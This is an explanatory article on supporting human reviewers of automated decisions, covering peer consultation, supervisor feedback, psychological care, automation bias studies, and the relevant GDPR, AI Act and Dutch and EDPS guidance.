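# Support for human reviewers of automated decisions: peer consultation, supervisor feedback and psychological care

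## What reviewer support is and why it matters

Reviewer support is the help that colleagues, supervisors and employers give to people who check automated decisions. It consists of advice from colleagues on doubtful cases, feedback from supervisors on past decisions, and psychological care for reviewers whose cases distress them. Benefits agencies, police forces, insurers, employers and social media companies use software that scores or flags individual cases. Many of them have a reviewer check the result and approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Regulators and researchers also call reviewers assessors, operators, overseers or moderators.

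Suppose fraud-detection software marks a benefits claimant as high risk, and a reviewer opens the file. The address field is empty, and one payment is 145,000 euros where all the others are near 1,450. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance for organisations from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), uses the same two examples and notes that both may be innocent. A claimant with a protected address has a good reason to leave the field blank, and a misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look suspicious.

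Working alone, she can compare the payment with the earlier ones, spot the comma, ring the claimant about the address and, if her office allows it, reject the risk mark. But she cannot tell whether other reviewers treat blank addresses as she does, and she cannot learn whether her last twenty rejections were right unless somebody who knows how those cases ended tells her. If the software mishandles every protected address in the country, she sees only the few that reach her queue. A protected address can also mean that the claimant is hiding from someone violent, so the file may contain details that she keeps thinking about after work.

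When she rejects the mark, she makes an override, a decision to depart from the automated output. This is hard because people tend to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment on this bias in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside a category that an AI system had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists. Citing research on aviation, the EDPS adds that time pressure can make the bias worse.

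Reviewers can also trust software too little. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust software they know to be more accurate than they are and let their own prejudices influence the decision. Good support therefore helps reviewers override wrong outputs and accept correct ones, rather than aiming for more overrides.

### Quasi-automation

A human reviewer may formally make every decision but in practice only confirm the machine's output. Ben Wagner, then a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called this quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019). He defined it as the inclusion of humans as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated decision system.

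Wagner drew the idea from three kinds of work. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. Border police receive the names of air passengers whom an algorithm has matched to a criminal profile. Officers may in theory ignore the match, but Wagner judged it highly unlikely that they would, partly because police forces use each search to test whether the algorithm works. Facebook's outsourced moderators earned little and had a few seconds for each item, and a second algorithm checked their answers for consistency.

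What worried Wagner was the legal effect. Many rules on automated decisions apply only where no human takes part, so a company can escape them by adding one. The person it adds may then carry the blame for the machine's mistakes, a danger that Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, has also raised. Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising such a job:

1. Time: the less time the reviewer has for the task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
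2. Qualification: the less qualified she is for the specific task, the more likely it is.
3. Liability: the more legal liability she bears for failures, the more likely it is that she is there to absorb it.
4. Support: higher levels of psychosocial or other support, which help her do the task sustainably, speak against quasi-automation.
5. Adaptation: the more she must adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her, the more the process is quasi-automated.
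6. Access to information: she must have all the relevant information to be able to decide correctly.
7. Agency: she should have the authority to change the decision and should use it regularly. If she disagrees with the machine only very rarely, her agency is probably insufficient.

Wagner gives the criteria no weights or cut-off, so they can guide a judgement but cannot produce a score. The agency criterion needs particular care because a count of overrides can make a good reviewer look passive. If the software errs in 2 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer overrides it only twice. No one can tell whether a low count is a bad sign without knowing how many outputs were wrong.

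### Does support show that a reviewer really decides?

Most of the seven criteria concern the decision itself: how long it takes, who makes it, what the reviewer can see and whether she can change it. Support is less directly related to the decision, and Wagner argues only briefly for including it. Many of these tasks demand intense concentration, and many require disturbing decisions in a short time. A reviewer needs help to keep doing this work, and an employer that provides that help is less likely to be using her as a rubber stamp.

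Support that keeps reviewers fit to work should also help them judge well, because tired or distressed reviewers have less attention for evidence that contradicts the machine. The EDPS holds that sorting images of violence and child abuse, often without counselling, harms content moderators and weakens their moderation. The link is plausible, but neither the EDPS's example nor any of Wagner's three cases compares supported reviewers with unsupported ones, so they don't establish how large the effect is.

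Wagner's criterion also treats spending on support as a sign that an employer wants its reviewers' judgement, but this inference is weaker. Suppose a platform gives every moderator a counsellor and a paid session each week, but keeps the limit of a few seconds per item and the algorithm that checks for consistency. The job now looks much better on the support criterion, even though the moderator has no more time, information or freedom to disagree. An employer may pay for counselling because the material harms people, because it fears lawsuits or because staff keep leaving, and each of these reasons can apply even if it has no use for the moderators' judgement.

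Psychological care might have eased the strain on reviewers in two public programmes, but it would not have given them room to decide differently. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of help. Advisers had formal power to change a job seeker's group, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. In theory, staff could stop a faulty notice, and they understood enough to do so, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

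Help from superiors can even make a reviewer more likely to accept the machine's output. In the Polish case, researchers cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that a trainer, whose job was to help staff, had accurately warned them against correcting the profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's stated or implied interests ahead of fairness. A supervisor who gives feedback also communicates those interests, whether or not she means to.

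A lack of support is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who checks lateness alerts in a warehouse may need no counselling, and may exercise full judgement with only a colleague at the next desk to help her. A lack of support counts against an employer when the job calls for support, which depends on the cases, the pace and the people.

Wagner's criterion still holds in a narrower form. Support is good evidence of real judgement when it informs the decision and the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it. For example, she might ask a colleague about a doubtful case before signing. Counselling alone is evidence that the employer recognises a harm. That harm is a good reason to provide it, but an auditor should not accept counselling as proof that reviewers are thinking about the cases.

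### Support, training, authority and interface design

Good review depends on training, authority, interface design and support. The differences between them matter because organisations that lack one often try to supply another instead. Training gives a reviewer knowledge and skill before a case arrives, such as an understanding of how the algorithm works and where it tends to fail. Authority is her right to depart from the algorithm's output without being punished. Interface design determines what she sees on the screen and how easily she can act on it. Support is what other people do for her in connection with the cases she handles.

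An example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens shows how easily these get mixed up. A manager receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to make changes in the system. His judgement is sound and he may well have the authority to correct the error, but he lacks instruction and perhaps a usable correction function. A confidential adviser could not help him with this. A colleague who knew the procedure could help him fix this one case, but the next manager would have the same problem.

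Better software does not remove reviewers' need for support from other people. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of them with a machine's recommendation and an explanation of it. The clinicians chose worse when the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited and easy to read. An explanation can make a bad output more persuasive, but a colleague who has not seen it may still notice what it leaves out. Employers should also improve the interface, for example by involving reviewers in its design, but that is software design rather than reviewer support.

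A maximum number of cases per shift is a rule about the job, and the Dutch authority treats it separately from support. But workload affects support, because reviewers can consult someone only if the rota leaves time for it.

Within these limits, support comes in three kinds. Consultation usually comes first. In peer consultation, the reviewer asks one or more fellow reviewers about a case before she decides it. If they disagree or can't answer the question, she can escalate, passing the case or the disagreement to someone with more authority or expertise. In the benefits office, a colleague might tell her that a blank address usually means the person is under protection, and show her where to confirm it.

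Supervisor feedback comes after the decision. A supervisor tells the reviewer how well she decided past cases and why a particular decision was right or wrong. Without feedback, she may repeat the same mistake for years, because people often don't come back after being wrongly refused and have no reason to after being wrongly approved. Feedback therefore depends on someone finding out what the right decisions were, which can't be learned from counting how often she overrode the automated system.

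Psychological care protects the reviewer's wellbeing. It includes preparation for distressing material, relief and time away during the work, and access to a counsellor or clinician afterwards. Reviewers of child abuse images need more of it than reviewers of parking fines. A family-services reviewer may need all three kinds of support for a single case: a colleague's view of the risk score, a supervisor's later account of what happened to the child, and somebody to talk to if the case ended badly.

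### The legal basis

Two European laws bear on reviewer support, but only one mentions it, and that law does not yet apply to most of the relevant systems. The other law already applies.

The older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal consequences for a person or otherwise significantly affect her (Article 22(1)). There are exceptions, but when an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives her a right to human intervention after the automated decision. If a human takes a meaningful part before the decision is made, it is not solely automated and the restriction does not apply. Whether a decision is restricted can therefore depend on what counts as meaningful, which the Regulation does not define.

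European data protection authorities filled part of the gap with joint guidelines in 2017. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the available input and output data. These tests do not mention support. Training also has a basis in case law, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Under the GDPR, support therefore matters as evidence that reviewers really decide. An organisation can point to it, and a regulator can ask why it is missing.

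In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) addressed how the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, selects people as risks. One of its conditions was that significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. In its published response, the Belastingdienst summarised the authority's concern that such intervention did not always take place, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. An employer with good reviewers but poor records could face the same problem of proof.

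The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, when the system is classed as high-risk. Paragraph 2 of *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires them to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support is a separate requirement, so a deployer cannot meet it just by training reviewers and giving them authority. The article does not define support, which could mean a second reviewer, a technical helpdesk, counselling or all of these. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The most natural reading of "necessary" is that it depends on the job, so a deployer would have to find out what its reviewers need before it could claim to have provided it.

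Deployers would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm White & Case dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026 in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and Article 26 is in section 3. Article 26(2) will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and public benefits. For AI systems under Annex I, which deals with regulated products, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The timeline also includes a separate deadline under Article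 111(2), apparently August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. A public body should check which date applies to its own system before making plans.

### The Dutch guidance and the EDPS checklist

The Dutch authority has gone further than either law in spelling out what support might mean. Its consultation draft of March 2025 devotes a short passage to the subject, next to passages on timing, workload and authority. Reviewers, the passage begins, make decisions with far-reaching consequences in a relatively short time, and this takes a lot of attention. Sufficient support "may be an indication of meaningful human intervention". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives three examples: a confidential adviser, reviewers who turn to one another, and team review, which spreads the mental load of a decision over several people. Four questions for employers follow:

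- Do reviewers have access to sufficient (mental) support when they need it?
- Is there a confidential adviser, officer or trusted person?
- Can reviewers ask each other for help?
- Do training courses pay attention to resilience?

Like Wagner's criterion, the passage is weak because it treats the presence of support as a sign of real decision-making. An employer could answer yes to all four questions by putting a name on the intranet and spending an hour on the subject in the induction course. None of the questions covers whether reviewers use the help, whether they have time for it, or whether it has ever changed a decision. The last question, on training, expects the reviewer to become tougher but doesn't require the employer to change the work. The passage also omits supervisor feedback, though elsewhere in the draft the authority asks whether quality checks lead to feedback and suggests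 telling reviewers how accurately they handle algorithmic outputs. Still, the passage has the clear merit of naming both help among colleagues and psychological care, where the AI Act has a single undefined word.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens closed the consultation in April 2025 and published a summary of the responses in May, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The summary contains no comment on the support passage, but one respondent recommended a written escalation process setting out what reviewers can do if they doubt the algorithm or its results. Several asked how an organisation can avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process, and others wanted managers trained as well as reviewers. Respondents also asked for attention to AI literacy and for clarity about the document's legal status.

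The final version appeared on 23 July 2025. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help for organisations and describes the same four themes as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. A summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that reviewers must now have adequate AI literacy (*Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Respondents had raised that term, which the draft did not use in its pages on competence. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions an escalation process or any revision of the support passage. An employer that wants to rely on the March wording would therefore need to compare it with the July text first.

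EU institutions can also use the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), a self-assessment tool that covers escalation procedures, independent second checks of high-stakes decisions, workload limits and cool-down periods (protected time away from review after demanding decisions). The EDPS states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool", so a completed checklist can reveal gaps but cannot show that an institution has met its legal duties.

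## Finding out what support a particular review job needs

An employer that must provide the "necessary" support under the AI Act can ask reviewers what support their particular job needs. It can also apply a general rule, such as providing a counsellor and a senior colleague for everyone.

In its 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls it good practice to involve reviewers in designing both the process and the algorithm, because managers and developers may be too far from the work to understand it. It advises organisations to test an algorithm with reviewers before deploying it, to find out how much time reviewers need, what knowledge they lack and which facts the algorithm leaves out. A footnote suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented data if necessary. The organisation can record the results in its data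 protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. After launch, the organisation should still be able to change the process and the algorithm when reviewers report problems.

This advice concerns software and procedure, and the draft's short passage on support doesn't tell employers to ask reviewers what help they want. But employers could easily apply the same advice to support, since a trial run that shows how long a case takes can also show whom the reviewer wants to ask about it.

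### How to consult reviewers

Suppose the benefits office wants to know what help its fraud reviewers need. A survey that asks "Do you have enough support?" would mostly measure how content or how cautious they are. The office will learn more if somebody watches the work and then asks about it:

1. Someone other than the line manager sits with several reviewers through real cases. They should include a newcomer, an experienced reviewer and anyone who works nights, at home or for a contractor.
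2. The observer notes where each reviewer hesitates, whom she asks, and what she does when nobody is free. A few days later he asks which cases she still thinks about.
3. He talks to reviewers alone as well as in a group. A group is good at bringing out common problems and disagreements about how to decide. A reviewer is more likely to admit in private that she is afraid of her supervisor or can't sleep after certain files.
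4. The employer drafts the support in terms that someone could check, such as who answers questions and during which hours. It tells the reviewers which requests it refused and why.
5. The reviewers try the arrangement for some weeks. The observer then asks what they used, what they avoided and what they still lack.
6. The employer repeats the exercise when the software, the caseload or the type of case changes.

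An observer in the benefits office might learn things about a reviewer that her manager could not learn from her override figures. The reviewer might stop for four minutes at a blank address, then message a friend in another department for help. The friend isn't on a rota, so the help will end when he changes jobs. Three days later, she might mention the file of a woman hiding from her former husband.

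### Two studies of oversight work

Cedric Faas, a computer scientist at Saarland University, and his colleagues used similar methods in two studies. Both were about screen design, so they offer only indirect evidence on support from other people.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with twelve experienced graders, six from computer science and six from psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI model had given 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Each participant first reflected on the experience alone, and then each group of three sorted its members' notes into common themes. In another session, each group designed its ideal screen on paper.

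Most participants began by regrading every answer, although their job was to oversee the AI, and later judged this inefficient. One said the layout had led them back into old grading habits. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the work in their free time. The conversations pointed to unclear instructions and a misleading screen, but a manager with only the output figures would have seen slow staff. The participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact with others. Both computer science groups wanted to discuss answers with fellow reviewers, and one added a "Board of Shame" for sharing the funny and strange ones.

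Some of their other wishes might have made the review worse. Three of the four groups wanted the AI to act as a colleague they could discuss answers and share responsibility with. Faas and colleagues warn that treating an AI this way risks bias and over-reliance. An employer that consults its reviewers should therefore still judge each request by its likely effect on their decisions.

The participants had never used AI support for grading and did the task for only 20 minutes, so the workshops mainly captured first impressions. The researchers also acknowledge that on-screen support can't meet every need. For example, supervisors can provide feedback, and they should avoid giving people an unmanageable workload.

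*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of a real review job, which followed eight university tutors for three months. Alongside their teaching and marking, the tutors reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. A researcher observed twelve weekly staff meetings without taking part. The tutors also completed four questionnaires and attended two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. In week nine the researchers made six changes to the system, including adding a page where tutors could share a conversation and comment on it.

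At the first workshop, the tutors complained that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. None of them mentioned contact with other tutors. At the second workshop, after about three weeks with the new functions, five of the eight said they valued the contact with each other that these allowed. The tutors also revealed that they had been sharing conversations through private channels before the page existed.

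The first workshop had therefore missed help that the tutors were already giving one another. People may not ask for help they have never had, or help they already get informally. This is a good reason to watch reviewers at work and let them try an arrangement before settling on it.

In the questionnaires, however, all but one tutor rated the work as offering no more human connection after the changes than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page made the tutors notice how little contact the work gave them. That is possible, but eight people's ratings are not enough to tell whether it is right.

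The tutors also noticed that they were judging similar conversations in opposite ways, and they asked for a common standard. The researchers concluded that no screen could supply one, because management has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The two studies support particular steps in the procedure, especially the trial period, but they don't show that consulting reviewers works better than applying a general rule, because neither study compared the two approaches. Neither measured whether better support led to better decisions. All twenty participants came from universities, and their tasks involved no violent or abusive material.

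### The case for consultation

The support reviewers need depends on the pace, stakes and content of their work. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a paper on workplace AI, ties workers' needs to the role the software plays. According to the paper, workers who make the decision themselves need explanations that help them check the output against their own reasoning. Those who must answer to customers for a decision the AI has made need reasons and alternatives they can pass on in conversation. Experience matters too, as experts may want a short signal for quick checking while trainees learn from a fuller account.

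The paper's reasoning about explanations also applies to support from colleagues. An experienced reviewer may need a second opinion twice a month, while a newcomer may need somebody beside her all day.

People who do the same job also differ. In the grading workshops, one psychology group stressed that people vary in how much social contact they want from such work. They may well differ more when the material is distressing. One moderator may cope with footage of road accidents but not with anything involving a child, and her employer can't know this unless she tells someone.

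Reviewers also know why a form of support fails. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) concerns red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to provoke harmful output, and draws on earlier research about content moderators. Moderators in that research said they avoided mental health services because they feared traumatising the professional with what they had seen. An employer that checked only whether it had hired a counsellor would have missed this. The paper suggests that employers pay current and former moderators to provide organised peer support. Reviewers might not all prefer that to talking to a therapist, so an employer would have to ask them before replacing one with the other.

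### The case for general rules

Consultation depends on people speaking freely, and many reviewers have reason not to. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Poland's employment advisers rarely corrected a profile because they feared punishment. They probably would not have told their managers that they needed help, either. The authority also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly.

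Contractors are in an even weaker position. *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that moderators' access to mental healthcare through their work depends largely on how they are employed. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, sampled contractors internationally as well as moderators in the United States. It calls for care for people who work alone or with contractors, as well as for those inside technology companies. A contracting firm may consult its moderators carefully and still be unable to give them what they ask for, because its client decides how fast they work and how much the firm is paid.

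Reviewers' silence doesn't reliably show that they are fine, even where nobody is afraid to speak. The tutors in Saarland mentioned their review work less and less at weekly meetings, yet at the last workshop they still found it repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. A manager at those meetings might have concluded that the problem had gone away. Distress is harder to raise than boredom, particularly if a reviewer doubts that the conversation will stay confidential. *I've Seen Enough* used clinical diagnostic interviews conducted by trained assessors, and a team meeting is unlikely to reveal as much.

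*Human review*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists measures that an auditor can look for, including a manageable caseload, adequate training and a log of overrides with the reasons for each. An organisation that has outsourced the review should check that the other company carries it out as directed.

Organisations may handle human review unevenly when left to themselves. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently. Its accompanying draft guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of criteria for meaningful review, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. If every employer instead set its own standard through consultation, an inspector who found little support would struggle to tell whether the reviewers needed little or were afraid to ask for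 more.

Consulting reviewers about their support can also make it unclear who is responsible for it. According to a summary by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, respondents to its draft warned that involving reviewers can lend a system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They were discussing automated decisions, but an employer whose support for reviewers failed could similarly say that the reviewers had chosen it. Management should therefore decide on the support and answer for it, even when it gives reviewers what they asked for.

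### A fixed minimum with consultation on the rest

An employer can guarantee some support to everyone and consult reviewers about the rest. The guaranteed part should cover help that people may be afraid to request and that an outsider can verify. It might consist of:

- a named person who answers questions about cases during working hours;
- feedback from somebody who knows how past cases turned out;
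- confidential care, from a provider clearly separate from the employer, wherever reviewers see distressing material;
- a caseload that leaves time to use all of this.

The minimum would cover contractors as well as employees. Consultation with reviewers would determine who gives the help, how often and in what form. It could add to the minimum but not reduce it, so reviewers who asked for nothing would still have basic support.

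Some employers would provide only the minimum. To make that harder, the rule could also require them to consult reviewers and keep a written record of what reviewers asked for and why the employer refused any request. An inspector could then read the record and speak to a few reviewers in private. An employer could still coach its staff or choose which of them to consult, but deceiving anyone would take more effort.

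Deciding how much support the minimum should include is also difficult. A level that suits people who check parking fines would do little for people who watch footage of killings, and a level that suits the second group would waste money on the first. Basing the level of care on how distressing the material is would solve part of the problem, but someone then has to classify the jobs. An employer can save money by calling the material mild, so it should not classify the jobs alone.

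Fear would still limit what reviewers asked for beyond the minimum, but an outside interviewer can help. Faas and his colleagues chose not to be part of the team that ran the statistics lecture so that the tutors could talk openly. A small office could borrow an interviewer from another department.

Combining general rules with consultation is the better choice because rules tend to fit badly where the work is unusual, while consultation tends to fail where reviewers have little power. None of these studies tested the combination, so this argument rests on how the two methods work. *I've Seen Enough* calls for trials of organisational and interface changes for moderators, which could include the combination.

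### One rule applied to three jobs

Suppose a rule entitles every reviewer to an answer from a senior colleague within one working day, a monthly report on their accuracy, and six counselling sessions a year. A bank, a child-protection service and a moderation company all comply and pass inspection.

The bank's loan reviewer gets most of what she needs. She can leave a doubtful application until the next day, and she may never use the counselling. But the observer notices that she hesitates whenever an applicant is self-employed, and that her senior colleague knows no more about irregular income than she does. In private, she says she dreads phoning people to explain a refusal that the software recommended. Consultation could give her a named specialist in small-business lending, and a colleague to help her prepare the difficult calls, with reasons and alternatives she can offer the customer.

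The child-protection screener reads reports of suspected neglect alongside a risk score and decides before the end of her shift whether to send a caseworker, so an answer within one working day comes too late. The monthly report is of little use to her because the outcome of a case may take a year to emerge. When the observer returns, the screener talks about a family whose file she closed in spring and says nobody ever told her what happened to the children. She needs an experienced screener on call throughout the shift and a second person to share the decision to close a high-scoring case. She also wants to know how her cases ended, but a colleague might prefer not to know, so the service should ask each screener separately.

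The rule falls furthest short of what the moderator of violent video needs. Moderators make thousands of complex decisions with varying exposure to egregious content, according to *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025). By the time a senior colleague answers her question, she has judged hundreds more clips. She doesn't use her six counselling sessions because she doesn't want to describe the clips to a stranger and suspects that her employer will hear about it. She says nothing in the group meeting, but when she is alone with an outside interviewer, she asks for paid time with a former moderator and a way to pass on clips that involve children.

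Her employer could arrange the meetings with a former moderator. Time away from the queue and a right to pass on clips are harder to arrange, because the company's contract with a platform fixes the number of clips per hour. She will get all the support identified through consultation only if the minimum also binds the platform.

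## When help must be available and how much staff time it takes

Help with a judgement is useful only while the reviewer can still change the outcome, so an answer within one working day is soon enough for the loan reviewer but not for the child-protection screener or the video moderator. An employer should therefore set the deadline for help by working back from the moment a decision takes effect.

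The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls this period a critical window, when a person can still review an output and intervene before it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Advice on an open case supports real-time oversight, whereas a monthly accuracy report supports systemic oversight and comes too late to help a claimant whose benefit stopped three weeks earlier.

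Sometimes an algorithm has already made a judgment by the time the reviewer gets involved, which leaves little opportunity to consult anyone beforehand. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies data from which a person draws the conclusion. A teacher who receives the data can ask a colleague what they mean before anyone has labelled the pupil. If the algorithm has already applied the label, the teacher can only object to it.

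### One case from assignment to aftermath

Suppose the benefits office pays claimants at 4 p.m., and a fraud flag stops a payment unless a reviewer rejects the flag before then. A reviewer receives a flagged file at 10:30 a.m.

Before a reviewer opens a case, the most useful help is a supervisor who can reassign it. She may know the claimant, or may already have had three distressing files that morning. Reassigning the case takes a minute, but if the claimant is her neighbour, doing it after she has read the file can't undo what she has learned.

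The reviewer reads the claim before her screen shows the software's mark, and sees that the address field is blank. She now has questions of fact, such as which register lists protected addresses. A colleague can answer these without knowing that the software has marked the case. A course on protected addresses would have helped if she had taken it last month, but it would now come too late for this file.

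Then she sees the mark. She now needs to know which data the software used and whether other reviewers have noticed it marking blank addresses this week. She can no longer form a judgement independent of the mark, but a colleague who hasn't seen it can, if she describes the facts before mentioning the mark.

By eleven the reviewer is unsure about the case because the register has no entry for the claimant. If an adviser suggests ringing the claimant, she will need about 40 minutes to make the call, write her reasons and correct the decision. She therefore needs the adviser's answer by 3:20 to finish before the payment run at four.

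When a reviewer decides to reject an automated mark, a second reviewer can check her decision before it takes effect, and someone who knows the software can show her how to enter the override. If the second reviewer doesn't look at the file until the next morning, the decision has already taken effect and he can only start a correction.

After four o'clock, help with this case can only repair the effects of a mistake. If she wrongly let the mark stand, the office can pay the claimant late and cover any bank charges. A supervisor's feedback may arrive months later and will help later claimants. A reviewer may need psychological care before, during or long after a case.

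### The right to hold a case

A reviewer can use an adviser's answer only if it arrives before she has to decide the case. She therefore needs the right to put the case on hold, pause the time allowed for it and do other work until the answer comes. Without that right, she has to either wait with nothing to do or guess at the decision.

A hold also affects the claimant. If her payment stops while two officials discuss her address, she may miss her rent, and the office in effect treats the fraud mark as correct until they finish. The rule on holds must therefore specify what happens to payments in the meantime. This office could keep paying her, because it can recover an overpayment more easily than she can get back a lost flat.

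The rule for holding cases should also set a time limit and name the person who takes over when the reviewer's shift ends, or cases will pile up in the held queue. Some reviewers will use holds to avoid difficult files. A short written question attached to each hold makes this easier to spot and saves the adviser time. Held cases should not count against the reviewer as late.

Holding one case will not help much if the fault lies in the software. A reviewer who meets five wrongly marked blank addresses in a morning should be able to report a fault that affects every such claimant. The EDPS checklist includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. A reviewer needs both this authority and the power to hold a single case, because she will rarely stop the whole system over one doubtful file.

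Some decisions can't be put on hold, such as those the child-protection screener must make before her shift ends. Her employer can answer her questions before those that can wait, and can ask her to report doubtful cases after a first look instead of leaving them until last. It should also decide in advance what she does if no answer comes. The safest default depends on which mistake does more harm and which is easier to reverse. An unnecessary visit distresses a family, but a missed one may leave a child in danger, so the default might be to send a caseworker. On a video platform, the moderator who gets no answer could hide a doubtful clip for an hour.

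A live system may act before a reviewer can consult anyone. If the software has already frozen a bank account, the reviewer needs the power to lift the freeze while she consults. Where the system acts within seconds, as a partly self-driving car does, there is no time to consult, so the organisation can't count consultation as a safeguard. The organisation must instead limit in advance what the system may do on its own, or keep a person in charge of the decision from the start.

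### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

The order in which a reviewer sees information also matters, because the first piece tends to anchor later judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures for the mammogram experiment that the EDPS describes. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

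Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings unremarkable with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases.

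One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's output. Psychologists class this as a cognitive forcing measure, one that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes people think. The EDPS suggests using it to detect automation bias in tasks that are not time-sensitive.

In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some immediately saw advice and an explanation from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, participants in these three "forcing" designs identified the right ingredient in 27% of answers, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately (d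 = 0.66, a medium to large effect). People with no AI identified it in 49% of answers, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Over all the questions, however, the forcing designs did no better (57% against 56%). People apparently also rejected some correct advice, which offset their gains on wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports cognitive forcing in general more than deciding first in particular.

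In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether professionals do better if they make a judgement before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results with the image, and the other recorded provisional diagnoses first. Among findings on which experts usually agree, the group that judged first was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). On these figures, judging first would improve accuracy only if the AI erred in more than a third of cases. The study was too small to establish such small differences, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. The calculation still shows that the value of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong.

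Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. Diagnosing first did not make them measurably slower, but it may have made them less willing to reconsider.

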